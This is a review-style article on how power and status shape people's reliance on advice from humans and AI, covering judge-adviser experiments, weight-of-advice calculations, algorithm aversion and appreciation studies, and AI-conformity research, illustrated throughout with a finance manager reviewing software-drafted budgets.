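# How power shapes decisions when people rely on AI products and recommendations

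## What are power, authority and status, and how is reliance on advice measured?

Psychologists and economists have long studied how a person's place in a hierarchy affects the decisions they make and whose advice they take. In nearly all of this research, the adviser, the assistant and the boss were people. AI systems now do some of the work of each. A chatbot gives health advice, an assistant program answers employees on a manager's behalf, and a delivery platform's software handles its couriers' pay and ratings. Researchers have therefore begun to study the same questions in people who work with machines, using the same concepts.

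One example can illustrate most of those concepts. A finance manager at a mid-sized company is responsible for the annual budgets. Software uses several years of spending records to draft a budget for every department and sends her the drafts. She reads them, changes what she wants, and signs them.

### Power, status and authority

*Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in organisations, defines power as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. The finance manager has power over the heads of department because they need money that she can grant or withhold, and they depend on her more than she depends on them. They must value the resource, so a manager who controls new posts has little power over a department head who wants no new staff. Power also shrinks when the weaker party can get the resource elsewhere, so the finance manager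 has less power over a research department with outside grants. Control over unpleasant things, such as cuts, is also a source of power.

Magee and Galinsky deliberately leave influence out of their definition of power, because power may or may not lead to influence and a definition that merged the two would make that impossible to test. Some scholars instead define power as the ability to enforce one's will. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, answers that enforcing one's will on someone who has not been persuaded always depends on controlling something that person wants, which can include information or expertise. So if only one analyst understands how the budgeting software calculates its figures, that analyst has some power over the finance manager, regardless of their formal ranks. It is less clear whether the software itself can hold power. It supplies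 information the manager needs but does not bargain with it, so it seems more useful to look at the people around it, such as the analyst, the vendor and whoever chose its assumptions.

A person's sense of power is how powerful they feel, which can differ from how much power they hold. A manager who controls forty million euros may still feel powerless if her board overrules her every year. Tost cites research on people in this position and doubts that holding power reliably makes people feel powerful. Psychologists usually measure the sense of power with a questionnaire. *It's All About Power*, which presents a German version of the standard questionnaire, treats the sense of power as both a lasting trait and a passing state. Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, divide it into a perceived ability to control others and a perceived ability to resist unwanted influence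 from them.

AI tools could plausibly make people feel more powerful without giving them more power. In interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), users linked their accumulated use of AI to gains in agency, meaning their capacity to act for themselves. One said that AI "helps me become more capable". Nathanael Fast, a professor at the University of Southern California who studies power, says in Melbourne Business School's *How will AI shape organisational power dynamics?* that people do feel more agency when they use language models. But he says this does not necessarily give them more power, and a worker who feels more agency may also fear that the model will take their job.

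Status is the respect and admiration a person receives from others, so an achievement that nobody notices adds nothing to it. Status and power often increase each other. Colleagues who think someone competent may entrust that person with a budget, and control of a budget may earn respect. But a person can also have one without the other. Tost imagines Pat, a respected member of a team, giving an order that a teammate called Sandy does not want to follow. If Sandy doesn't care about Pat's approval or the team's, Pat's status gives Sandy no reason to obey. If the finance manager's colleagues came to believe that she merely signs what the software sends, she would keep all her power over their money but lose some of their respect. Magee and Galinsky expect observers to judge such people harshly because they seem not to have earned their power.

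Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often lies with whoever has the information. The finance manager has full formal authority over budgets because none takes effect without her signature. She also has real authority if she checks the software's drafts against what she knows of the departments and corrects them. But if she has neither the time nor the data to question any figure, effective control shifts to the software's assumptions and the people who set them. Economists have a formal model of this shift. Tost observes that a role without any control over resources is a mere title. The manager still has more than a title, since she can always refuse to sign.

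### Two ways in which power changes decisions

*Power and decision making* (Fast and Schroeder, 2020) reviews the psychology of power with AI in mind and highlights two mechanisms. Power makes people more goal-oriented, and it activates social role expectations, which are beliefs about how someone in a given position should behave.

Three experiments in *From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) illustrate the first mechanism. In the first, people who held power in a group task were more likely than people without it to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. In the second, the researchers only primed people with power, bringing the idea of it to mind, and this made them more likely to do something about an annoying fan. In the third, priming led people to act in a social dilemma whether the action helped others or harmed them. According to Fast, in an article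 from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008), powerful people believe they can shape events and therefore try. This predicts that the finance manager will act when a draft lands on her desk, but not whether she will sign it at once to get the budget out, throw it away and write her own, or do something else.

According to role theory, people behave as others expect someone in their position to behave, largely because they fear being thought badly of. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) applied the theory to leaders, whom others expect to care for their subordinates and to stay in control. In the first of four studies, which had 2,507 participants in all, 206 American managers imagined that their company offered an AI assistant to collect feedback from their staff, and reported how likely they were to use it. Across the four studies, leaders were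 reluctant to use AI this way, even though one such assistant can hold hundreds of conversations at once. The belief that they could not signal care through a machine consistently explained their reluctance, while the wish for control mattered only in some contexts. A comparison with a human assistant showed that the reluctance was specific to AI, and it was strongest for sensitive issues. The managers in the first study stated their intentions about an imagined product, and a manager with sixty direct reports and a deadline may behave differently.

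Fast points out that people also expect the powerful to be more competent. A finance manager may therefore resist the software's figure just because people expect her to know her own numbers. But Tost argues that a sense of power also tends to bring a sense of responsibility, which makes people more responsive to the views and needs of others. So the framework gives no single prediction about whether power makes people better or worse listeners.

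Fast and Schroeder reason that people may feel powerful when they use some AI systems, especially digital assistants, because these can seem like low-power humans. They say it is unclear whether that feeling has the same consequences as power over a person. *Servant by default?* (Tschopp, Gieselmann and Sassenberg, 2023) offers some support for the idea that assistants seem like low-power humans. In its survey of 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Amazon's Alexa, users saw the relationship more as one of master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. But seeing the device as a servant was barely related to seeing it as human-like, which is a reason to doubt that commanding it feels like commanding a person.

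By the definition of power, a user has no power over an AI assistant, and at most a sense of power, because the assistant wants nothing that the user controls. The assistant also cannot form a bad opinion of the user, and in role theory the risk of a bad opinion is what keeps a boss considerate. If this reasoning is right, giving orders to an AI could produce the boldness that comes with power but less of the responsibility. This is a conjecture that an experiment could test.

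### How researchers give people power

To study the effects of power, experimenters need two groups that differ only in power. The most direct method is to randomly assign participants to be bosses or subordinates and give the bosses control over something real, such as how a reward is divided. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the role. But the role is brief, and the stakes are usually small.

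A simpler method is to ask participants to recall and describe an episode in which they had power over someone. This can isolate the sense of power because it changes how powerful participants feel without changing their control over resources. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues found in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effect depends on how easily people can recall such an episode. Someone who struggles to think of one may feel no more powerful afterwards.

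Researchers can also measure the power that people already have at work. That power has real consequences, but researchers did not assign it at random. If senior managers turn out to be overconfident, seniority may have made them so, or overconfident people may be promoted more often.

Because each method fails differently, agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one result. In *Power and overconfident decision-making*, Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012) used all three in five experiments: recalled episodes in the first three, measured power at work in the fourth and assigned roles in the fifth. Power led to overconfident decisions that lost powerful participants money. The link disappeared when people's power was not on their minds, and also when the researchers made them feel incompetent in the domain where they held power. Control over resources led to overconfidence only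 when people felt powerful. On this evidence, a finance manager might decide quite differently after software has repeatedly shown them to be wrong, even if they hold the same post.

Tost is more sceptical of the literature as a whole. Some experiments have found that changing people's actual power and changing their feeling of power affect behaviour differently, and she suspects that the most common methods have hidden the link between power and responsibility. People who are only recalling a time when they had power have no subordinates to answer to during the experiment. The same caution applies to claims about AI in the workplace that rest on recall alone.

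### The judge-adviser experiment

The standard way to measure reliance on advice is the judge-adviser experiment. A participant, the judge, makes a numerical estimate, say of the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise the first one, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. The adviser can be a person, a group or an algorithm. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the usual formula:

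weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the finance manager estimates next year's travel costs at 100 (in thousands of euros) before opening the draft. The software advises 140 and she settles on 120. She has moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had adopted 140. A final figure of 150 gives 1.25 and one of 90 gives −0.25, though values outside the range from 0 to 1 are rare, perhaps fewer than 5% of cases according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded.

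People generally move less than halfway toward the advice. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, or 39% of the way. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and one explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. The description of the adviser made the clearest difference. People moved 32% of the way when it suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The judge's age, gender and culture made no difference.

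However, an average can hide different responses to advice. If ten managers have a mean weight of 0.5, all ten might have moved halfway toward the software's recommendation, or five might have ignored it while five copied it. The difference matters to a company that wants to know whether anyone is checking the software. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues look for the separate strategies behind the continuous measure.

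A high weight is good only if the advice is good. The manager's compromise at 120 cut her error from 40 to 20 if travel costs 140, but raised it from 0 to 20 if travel costs 100. *Context of advice* states the general rule that equal weighting is right only when the advice is as reliable as one's own estimate. It gives the example of an experiment in which the advice came from a random number generator and so deserved no weight.

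The rule can be written as a formula if both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent. If s² is the variance of the judge's errors (their average squared size) and a² is the variance of the adviser's, the weight on the advice that minimizes the expected squared error is s² ÷ (s² + a²). When the two estimates are equally good, this weight is 0.5. When the manager's errors are typically twice as large as the software's, it is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so a manager who moves only halfway toward the software's estimate is relying on it too little.

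Both assumptions can fail. Software that learned from the manager's own past budgets will tend to repeat her mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right. She also has to know which of them is the better forecaster. Bednarik and Schultze's *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* compares averaging the two estimates, choosing one of them and weighting them by ability, and treats the judge's skill at detecting differences in ability as central to the problem. Bailey and colleagues warn that people lose the benefit of advice when they mistake good advice for bad, or give too much weight to bad advice that looks good.

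Algorithm aversion means relying less on advice because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means relying more on it for the same reason. Researchers can detect either by giving two groups identical advice, labeled as an algorithm's for one group and a person's for the other, and comparing how much weight each group gives it.

### Four positions an AI can hold

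The same model can have quite different roles, and *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) treats the role that people assign to an AI as one of the things that shape their behaviour towards it. An AI adviser offers a judgement that the person is free to ignore. The judge-adviser experiment fits this role almost exactly.

An AI in a subordinate role carries out orders, some of which affect other people. *The power to harm* (Gratch and Fast, 2022) describes assistants that interview applicants, evaluate workers and negotiate deals as their user dictates. The user can exercise a great deal of power through such an assistant, even though they may have no real power over the assistant itself.

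An AI acts as a superior when it assigns, instructs, evaluates or rewards workers, a practice called algorithmic management. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, point to gig-economy platforms, where algorithms already handle onboarding, customer reviews and payment. In this role, the AI's output controls resources that the worker values, although the company owns them.

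In the remaining position, the budgeting software drafts a figure and the finance manager approves it. The software is formally like a subordinate because she has the last word, but it may affect the decision more than any adviser would, because she sees its figure of 140 before forming her own. Weight of advice then can't be calculated, because she made no first estimate. If she signs at 140, her signature doesn't show whether she checked the figure and agreed with it or approved it without checking.

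## Do people with power listen less, and does that hold when the adviser is an AI?

Two sets of studies from the early 2010s, both with human advisers, found that people who feel powerful give less weight to advice than people who don't. The researchers offered different explanations. One is that power makes people surer of their own estimates, in which case they should discount advice from any source, including AI. The other is that powerful people resist experts because they see them as competitors, in which case they may have less reason to resist AI.

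### Power and confidence

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested the confidence explanation in four studies. The result was not obvious in advance, because if power makes people more goal-oriented, a powerful person who wants an accurate estimate should welcome accurate advice.

In the first study, See and colleagues surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Participants rated their own power at work, such as their say over pay and hiring, and their confidence in their judgement. About four colleagues of each participant then rated how open that person was to co-workers' opinions. People with more power were clearly more confident, but the link between power and advice taking was weak, with a raw correlation of −0.09, which is not statistically significant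 in a sample of this size. The link became significant, with a standardised coefficient of −0.12, when the researchers controlled for gender, length of acquaintance and whether colleagues considered the person a good leader.

The survey can't show why powerful people took less advice. They may have been more confident, or believed that a boss should look decisive. If they believed that, they may have misjudged their colleagues, who tended to rate people who took more advice as better leaders.

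In their second study, See and colleagues observed advice taking directly through a judge-adviser experiment. Sixty-three students estimated tuition fees at seven American universities and received another student's estimates as advice. Students who felt more powerful in their relationships were more confident and gave the advice less weight (standardised coefficient of −0.32). Their mood did not explain the link.

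In the last two studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants recall exercises to vary how powerful they felt. In the third study, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Those who had recalled having power moved 19% of the way towards the advice, compared with 28% for those who had recalled lacking it and 26% for a control group who had written about recent meals. Since the control group behaved much like the low-power group, feeling powerful seems to reduce people's use of advice more than feeling powerless increases it. The effect is modest. A finance manager whose first estimate is 100 and who is advised 140 would revise her estimate to about 108 if she moved 19% of the way and about 111 if she moved 28%.

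The advice in that experiment was always correct, so ignoring it was bound to reduce accuracy. The fourth study was a fairer test because its advice came from earlier participants and varied in quality. In it, 126 students estimated tuition fees. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19 and the low-power group 0.25. The groups' first estimates were about equally accurate, but the high-power group was more confident in them (3.78 versus 3.18 on a seven-point scale).

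After the advice, the high-power group's estimates were wrong by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748, a difference that is not significant at the conventional level (p = 0.086). If participants had always settled halfway between their own estimate and the advice, average error would have fallen by a further $1,542 in the high-power group and $498 in the low-power group (p = 0.013 for the difference). So there is good evidence that the high-power group missed more of the accuracy it could have gained from the advice, and weaker evidence that its final estimates were less accurate.

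In three of the four studies by See and colleagues, the link between power and advice taking was no longer significant once they accounted for confidence. In the coin experiment, though, the coefficient barely changed, from −0.16 to −0.14. The researchers also never manipulated confidence, so the evidence that it drives the effect is correlational even where power was randomly assigned.

### Why powerful people ignore experts

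In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) tested whether powerful people listen to advisers who know more than they do. In their first experiment, 107 students guessed the weights of three people from photographs and then did the recall exercise, which the researchers presented as a separate study of writing skills. The adviser's guesses were all within 5% of the true weight. The high-power group ignored the advice completely in 65.6% of judgements, compared with 34.2% in the control group and 25.7% in the low-power group.

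The low-power group copied the adviser's figure outright in 37.8% of judgements, compared with 3.0% for the high-power group. The groups differed little in how often they compromised. Low power therefore made people more likely to accept advice outright, which helps only when the advice is good, but it did not make them weigh advice more carefully.

The next two experiments varied the adviser's ability. In the second, 132 students estimated the value of jars of coins with help from an adviser who either had or had not done ten practice rounds with feedback. In the third, 199 students guessed people's weights with help from an adviser who had ranked either in the top 5% or in the middle of an earlier group. The table gives the share of judgements in which participants ignored the advice completely.

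| Experiment | Adviser | High power | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No practice | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Second | Ten practice rounds | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Third | Average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Third | Top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

Low-power participants ignored the better advisers much less often than the ordinary ones, while high-power participants ignored both about equally often. In the second experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.63 in the low-power group and 0.14 in the high-power group.

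Tost and colleagues attribute this to competition. Accepting that an expert knows better means admitting that you depend on the expert for information, and dependence reduces power. A powerful person may try to prove the expert wrong instead. In the third experiment, high-power participants with an expert adviser scored 5.70 on a seven-point scale of competitiveness, compared with 4.32 for low-power participants. With an average adviser, the scores were close, at 5.04 and 4.82.

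This is suggestive, but the competitiveness questions came after the final estimates and were about enjoying competition in general, not about the adviser. Competitiveness also explained only a small part of the effect. With an expert adviser, power lowered the weight of advice by about 0.05 through competitiveness and confidence, compared with a total effect of 0.23 across both types of adviser.

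The fourth experiment manipulated competition directly. The researchers had 202 adults, recruited online, recall having power, and told half of them that they would later compete with their adviser and the other half that they would cooperate. Those who expected to compete ignored experts in 38.7% of judgements, about as often as they ignored average advisers. Those who expected to cooperate ignored experts in 15.1% and average advisers in 36%. So powerful people can tell good advisers from ordinary ones when they expect to be on the same side. But the experiment had no neutral group for comparison, and the promise of cooperation may have created goodwill as well as removing rivalry.

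The effects in this paper are several times larger than those See and colleagues found, although both teams used the same kind of recall exercise. People who have just written about being powerful may guess how the researchers expect them to behave. Presenting the exercise as a separate study reduces that risk but does not remove it. The larger figures also call for caution because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an inquiry concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies this. The studies by See and colleagues, which Gino did not co-author, found a smaller effect in the same direction.

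### What the two explanations predict for AI

The confidence explanation is that powerful people listen less because they are surer of their own estimates. A finance manager who is certain that travel will cost 100 should resist a figure of 140 whether it comes from a colleague or from software. If confidence is the only reason, the gap in listening between more and less powerful people should be about as wide with an AI adviser as with a human one.

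The competitive explanation predicts a narrower gap when the adviser is an AI. An AI is not competing for a manager's job, and no colleague gains status over her when she accepts its figure. If rivalry makes powerful people discount experts' advice, they should accept advice more readily from an expert AI than from an expert colleague. Little should change with a mediocre AI, because powerful participants did not feel especially competitive with average advisers. The size of the change is hard to predict. Competitiveness explained little of the gap in Tost and colleagues' third experiment, but in their fourth, a promise of cooperation more than halved the rate at which people ignored experts, which suggests the change could be large.

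Both predictions are harder to apply in real offices. A manager may well compete with the analyst or vendor who understands the software. The competitive explanation also concerns unsolicited advice, whereas people usually ask a chatbot their own questions. See and colleagues suggest that power may matter less when people receive advice before forming a view, because they have no estimate of their own to feel confident about. The finance manager is in that position whenever she opens a finished draft.

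An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly give some participants power, label identical advice as coming from an AI or a person, and describe the adviser as expert or average. If only confidence matters, power should reduce the weight participants give to advice equally for both sources. If competition also matters, power should reduce the weight of expert advice less when participants think it came from an AI than when they think it came from a person.

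No published experiment appears to have varied people's power and then measured their reliance on AI advice. Anyone who claims that powerful people resist or welcome AI advice is extrapolating from studies of human advisers or relying on indirect evidence.

Some of that indirect evidence comes from people who feel expert, which is not the same as feeling powerful. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised some participants on every decision but gave others no advice on a random selection of decisions. The advice was equally good in both conditions, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

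Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as they made more decisions, even though it was always appropriate. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes stayed silent, but participants who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less advice from that AI. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgement.

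This shows that people who trust their own judgement can reject good advice even when no human rival is involved, which must be true if the confidence explanation is right. But the experiment doesn't show whether power alone would make a chief executive resist an AI's tax advice if she knew she understood little about tax. It also suggests that senior people may stop listening partly because they are tired, in which case an AI that gave advice less often might influence them more.

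### When executives consulted ChatGPT

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment on AI advice among people who hold power at work. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then forecast it again after either consulting ChatGPT or discussing the question with peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to peers became more conservative and more accurate.

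Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied too much on past trends and lacked the emotional caution a person might feel about a share that has risen a lot. They also suspect that the executives gave it too much authority, and that talking with peers made people more cautious.

The executives changed their forecasts after using ChatGPT, which is some evidence against a simple rule that powerful people ignore everyone. But the experiment had no low-power group, so it can't show how much junior staff would have changed theirs. We also can't calculate the weight of advice from the direction of a change alone, because it also depends on what ChatGPT told each executive.

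Peer discussion is also a difficult comparison because executives who talk with each other hear several opinions and some disagreement, whereas a person who consults ChatGPT may hear only one view. The difference between the groups could come from the number of opinions, the presence of other people or the use of AI.

The finding on accuracy is the most fragile because it rests on one stock, Nvidia, over one month. The ChatGPT users' optimism hurt their accuracy because the price fell short of their new forecasts. If the price had soared that month, the same optimism would have made their forecasts look accurate.

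It is also unclear whether the overconfidence had anything to do with rank. In the fourth study by See and colleagues, participants' confidence rose from 3.47 to 3.88 after they saw another student's estimates, with similar rises in the high-power and low-power groups. AI advice can also affect how people judge their own knowledge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were less willing to admit that they did not know an answer when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy did not restore this willingness to its level without AI, but it did make them more likely to override the advice, which made them more accurate. When participants could choose whether to see the advice, those with money at stake asked for it much less often. Executives whose bonuses depend on a forecast might therefore be more wary of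 ChatGPT.

### Senior people use AI more, but use is not deference

Surveys show that people at the top of organisations use AI more than the people who work for them. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analyses Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. In 2023, 16% of senior leaders used AI in their role at least a few times a week, compared with 8% of individual contributors, who are employees without a leadership role. Around the turn of 2026, the shares were in the low 40s for senior leaders and the low 20s for individual contributors, with supervisors at roughly 30% and project managers at roughly 35%. Senior leaders were still about twice as likely as individual contributors to use AI this often, but the gap in percentage points had more than doubled.

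Rank may not be the cause of the difference in AI use between leaders and staff. Part of the difference could reflect the tasks people do. About 57% of people in computing and mathematical occupations were frequent users in early 2026, compared with less than 15% in personal care and transport, and leaders write, plan and analyse more than many of their staff. Makridis also finds that employees who see a clear AI strategy in their organisation are about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, and senior leaders presumably know the strategy best because they help to write it.

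Even if rank did cause the difference, the figures would not show that leaders defer to AI. The survey measures how often people use AI, and the definition given to respondents covers any task that a computer does or enhances in place of a person. A director who has a chatbot polish her emails every morning is a frequent user, but she may never have asked it for a judgement. Another director might ask for its opinion every day and never change her mind, so her weight of advice would be zero. A junior analyst who pastes the chatbot's forecast into a report once a month uses AI less but defers to it completely.

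High AI use is therefore compatible with the confidence explanation, because a leader who is sure of her plan can use AI to find arguments for it. Company records of managers overriding AI recommendations come closer to measuring deference, but they usually lack the manager's first estimate.

### Leaders who feel incompetent about AI

Powerful people can lack confidence, and AI may make some leaders doubt themselves. In a 2026 talk reported by Melbourne Business School, Nathanael Fast argued that executives have too little time to keep up with such a fast-changing technology, and so are more likely to feel inadequate. When powerful people feel that way, he said, they can become aggressive or belittle their subordinates to protect their egos. His argument draws on earlier research on power and competence, and he did not present data on how leaders react to AI.

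Leaders who feel out of their depth with AI may listen more or less to advice. In 2012 experiments by Fast and colleagues, power did not make people overconfident if they felt incompetent. If powerful people listen less because they are overconfident, leaders who feel out of their depth should therefore listen more. But if Fast is right that feeling incompetent makes powerful people defensive, some will listen less, at least to other people. Which happens may depend on whether a leader can admit ignorance without losing face, for instance by asking a chatbot in private.

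Fast also suggested that younger employees who know AI well could overtake their superiors, and that people in power may try to protect their positions. They might then see the employee who uses the AI as a rival, although rivalry seemed to disappear when the adviser was a machine. The finance manager might accept a travel budget of 140 from her own software but reject the same figure from a young analyst who used AI.

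## What gives an AI's advice authority in the eyes of the person who receives it?

The finance manager's opinion of the software partly determines how far she moves towards its figure of 140. She may believe it forecasts better than she does, or sense that her company expects her to follow it. For some years, studies of how people judge software that gives advice seemed to contradict each other.

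### Aversion, then appreciation

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants preferred to leave a forecasting task to another person, even after seeing the algorithm forecast more accurately than that person and than themselves (recounted in Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*). This work gave algorithm aversion its name. By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people moved further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

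Experience with the algorithm explains part of the conflict. Gill and colleagues had people play many rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a program that suggested moves. Players relied on the program less if it made errors early on and more if it started well. Players who rejected a suggestion also tended to reject the next one, so after a bad start they might keep rejecting suggestions even if later ones were good.

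But seeing an algorithm make mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because many studies found aversion in people who had only read a description of it.

### The same advice under different descriptions

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that in earlier studies that found algorithm aversion, the human adviser was usually someone like a physician or a financial expert, while in those that found algorithm appreciation, the human was usually another participant. They suspected that people follow whichever adviser sounds more competent. Influence that comes from being seen as competent is called expert power.

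They tested this in three judge-adviser experiments with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some questions were analytical, such as estimating the length of a line, and others concerned taste, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. Unknown to participants, the advice was always their own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9. It contained no information, so any difference in its influence had to come from the label.

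In the first experiment, the human adviser was another worker and the machine was an "Artificial Intelligence System" with an impressive-sounding name. Hou and Jung described both as having outscored most participants in an earlier experiment. The average weight of advice was 0.57 for the AI and 0.45 for the human. In the second experiment, the human advisers were a group of experts in art education and creativity, and the machine was an algorithm that combined the answers of several online workers. This time the weight of advice was 0.58 for the humans and 0.45 for the algorithm. Whether the question was analytical or creative made no reliable difference.

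Participants also rated each adviser's expertise on three seven-point questions. The AI had the higher total in the first experiment (15.4 versus 12.4), and the experts had it in the second (16.6 versus 13.2). Once Hou and Jung accounted for these ratings, it no longer mattered whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

The third experiment compared six descriptions.

| Adviser as described to participants | Weight of advice |
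|---|---|
| Group of experienced experts | 0.69 |
| AI that outscored most participants | 0.61 |
| Computer picked at random | 0.56 |
| Algorithm built from workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Person picked at random | 0.44 |
| Worker who outscored most participants | 0.41 |

Across all six descriptions, machines and humans had about the same influence. But a researcher who compared only the AI with the high-scoring worker would have reported algorithm appreciation, and one who compared only the algorithm built from workers' answers with the experts would have reported aversion. The human descriptions differed from one another more than the machine descriptions did, which suggests that many of the conflicting results came from which human the machine was compared with.

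The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks. Most participants failed the quality checks, leaving 47 of 120 in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. After Hou and Jung corrected the third experiment for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the two ordinary humans, so no difference between a human and a machine was significant. Participants also rated the advisers after taking their advice, so some may have judged an adviser competent because they had just followed it.

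The first two experiments still show a reversal when the advice is identical. A vendor could therefore make a draft budget more persuasive to the finance manager by renaming the product. She might move further towards 140 if the program were described as "an AI that outperforms most controllers" than if the same program were described as "an average of past budgets".

### People can follow an AI they trust less

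In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) doubted that expert power could explain all the conflicting findings. In their first study, 196 people read two difficult legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea, and rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100. They then read an argument for one side from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor" and rated their support again.

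The AI and the human adviser were about equally persuasive. In the parole case, for example, arguments in favour raised support by 5.1 points and arguments against lowered it by 8.9, with no detectable difference between the two advisers. Yet people approved of the AI less. In the insanity case, the AI's approval rating was 49.1 and the human's was 59.0. The gap in the parole case was similar but not quite statistically significant. How much people approved of an adviser was unrelated to how much their views changed.

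In the second study, 211 people read opposing arguments from a human and an AI. Again, the two advisers were equally persuasive, but people preferred the human. They rated the AI's competence and reliability only slightly lower than the human's (3.14 versus 3.47) but its morality much lower (2.54 versus 3.48).

This is consistent with Hou and Jung, because participants thought the AI nearly as competent as the human, so expert power would predict roughly equal influence. It also shows that asking people whether they trust or approve of an AI is a poor way to find out whether it influences them.

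Hou and Jung's participants saw only a number, so they had little to judge it by except its source, while Aydin and Malle's participants could weigh an argument. How the source is described may therefore matter most when an AI gives a figure without explaining it, as budgeting software often does.

People may also prefer a human's advice even when they think an AI is more competent. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, concludes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision calls for personal treatment. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for identifying skin cancer, because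 they feel the doctor must understand their particular circumstances.

Some of these patients may think the AI is good at assessing skin cancer in general but bad at assessing their own skin, which would be consistent with expert power. But if "competence" covers everything a person might want from an adviser, no evidence could disprove the theory.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Many of these experiments took place before chatbots were in daily use, so the average may be a poor guide to the attitudes of a manager who consults one every morning.

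### Seeming right and fitting in

Since the 1950s, psychologists have distinguished two reasons people go along with others. People follow others because the others seem likely to be right, which is called informational influence, or because they want acceptance or fear disapproval, which is called normative influence. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer to a simple visual question in 37% of trials on average. Expert power works through informational influence. An AI would have normative influence if people followed it only because their office expected them to.

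One way to tell whether people have been persuaded or are only going along is to compare what they say in public with what they write in private, since someone who has been persuaded should give the same answer both times. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 people in Russia to respond to 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one life to save others, first aloud and then on an individual form. On 12 of the dilemmas, three groups first heard answers that went against common moral views. One group heard them from actors posing as fellow participants on a video call, and another from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. For the third group, the synthetic voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered without any influence.

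The AI that gave reasons swayed people significantly more than the AI that gave only answers. Its influence did not differ significantly from that of the human group, but with about 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The paper's description of its conformity index is also hard to follow, because the reference answers come from the control group even though the script was meant to contradict that group.

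When people faced a human group, 56% of their public, spoken answers differed from their private, written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not. So people often agreed with the human group without believing the answer, while those who agreed with the AI mostly meant it. One participant explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

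The comparison is not perfectly even, because one group faced several people and the others faced a single voice. People who heard bare answers from the AI also mostly kept their own opinions, so they had little to take back in private. The 2.6% figure is more informative, because people in that group did change their opinions.

At work, however, the AI usually has the employer's backing. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose that people then also feel normative pressure, because the organisation has given the algorithm a legitimate place in the work. In three studies from an earlier conference paper, they gave 1,085 workers simple tasks with objective answers. The workers followed an algorithm's clearly wrong recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. It is hard to believe that they all thought the algorithm knew better, although some may not have been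 paying attention.

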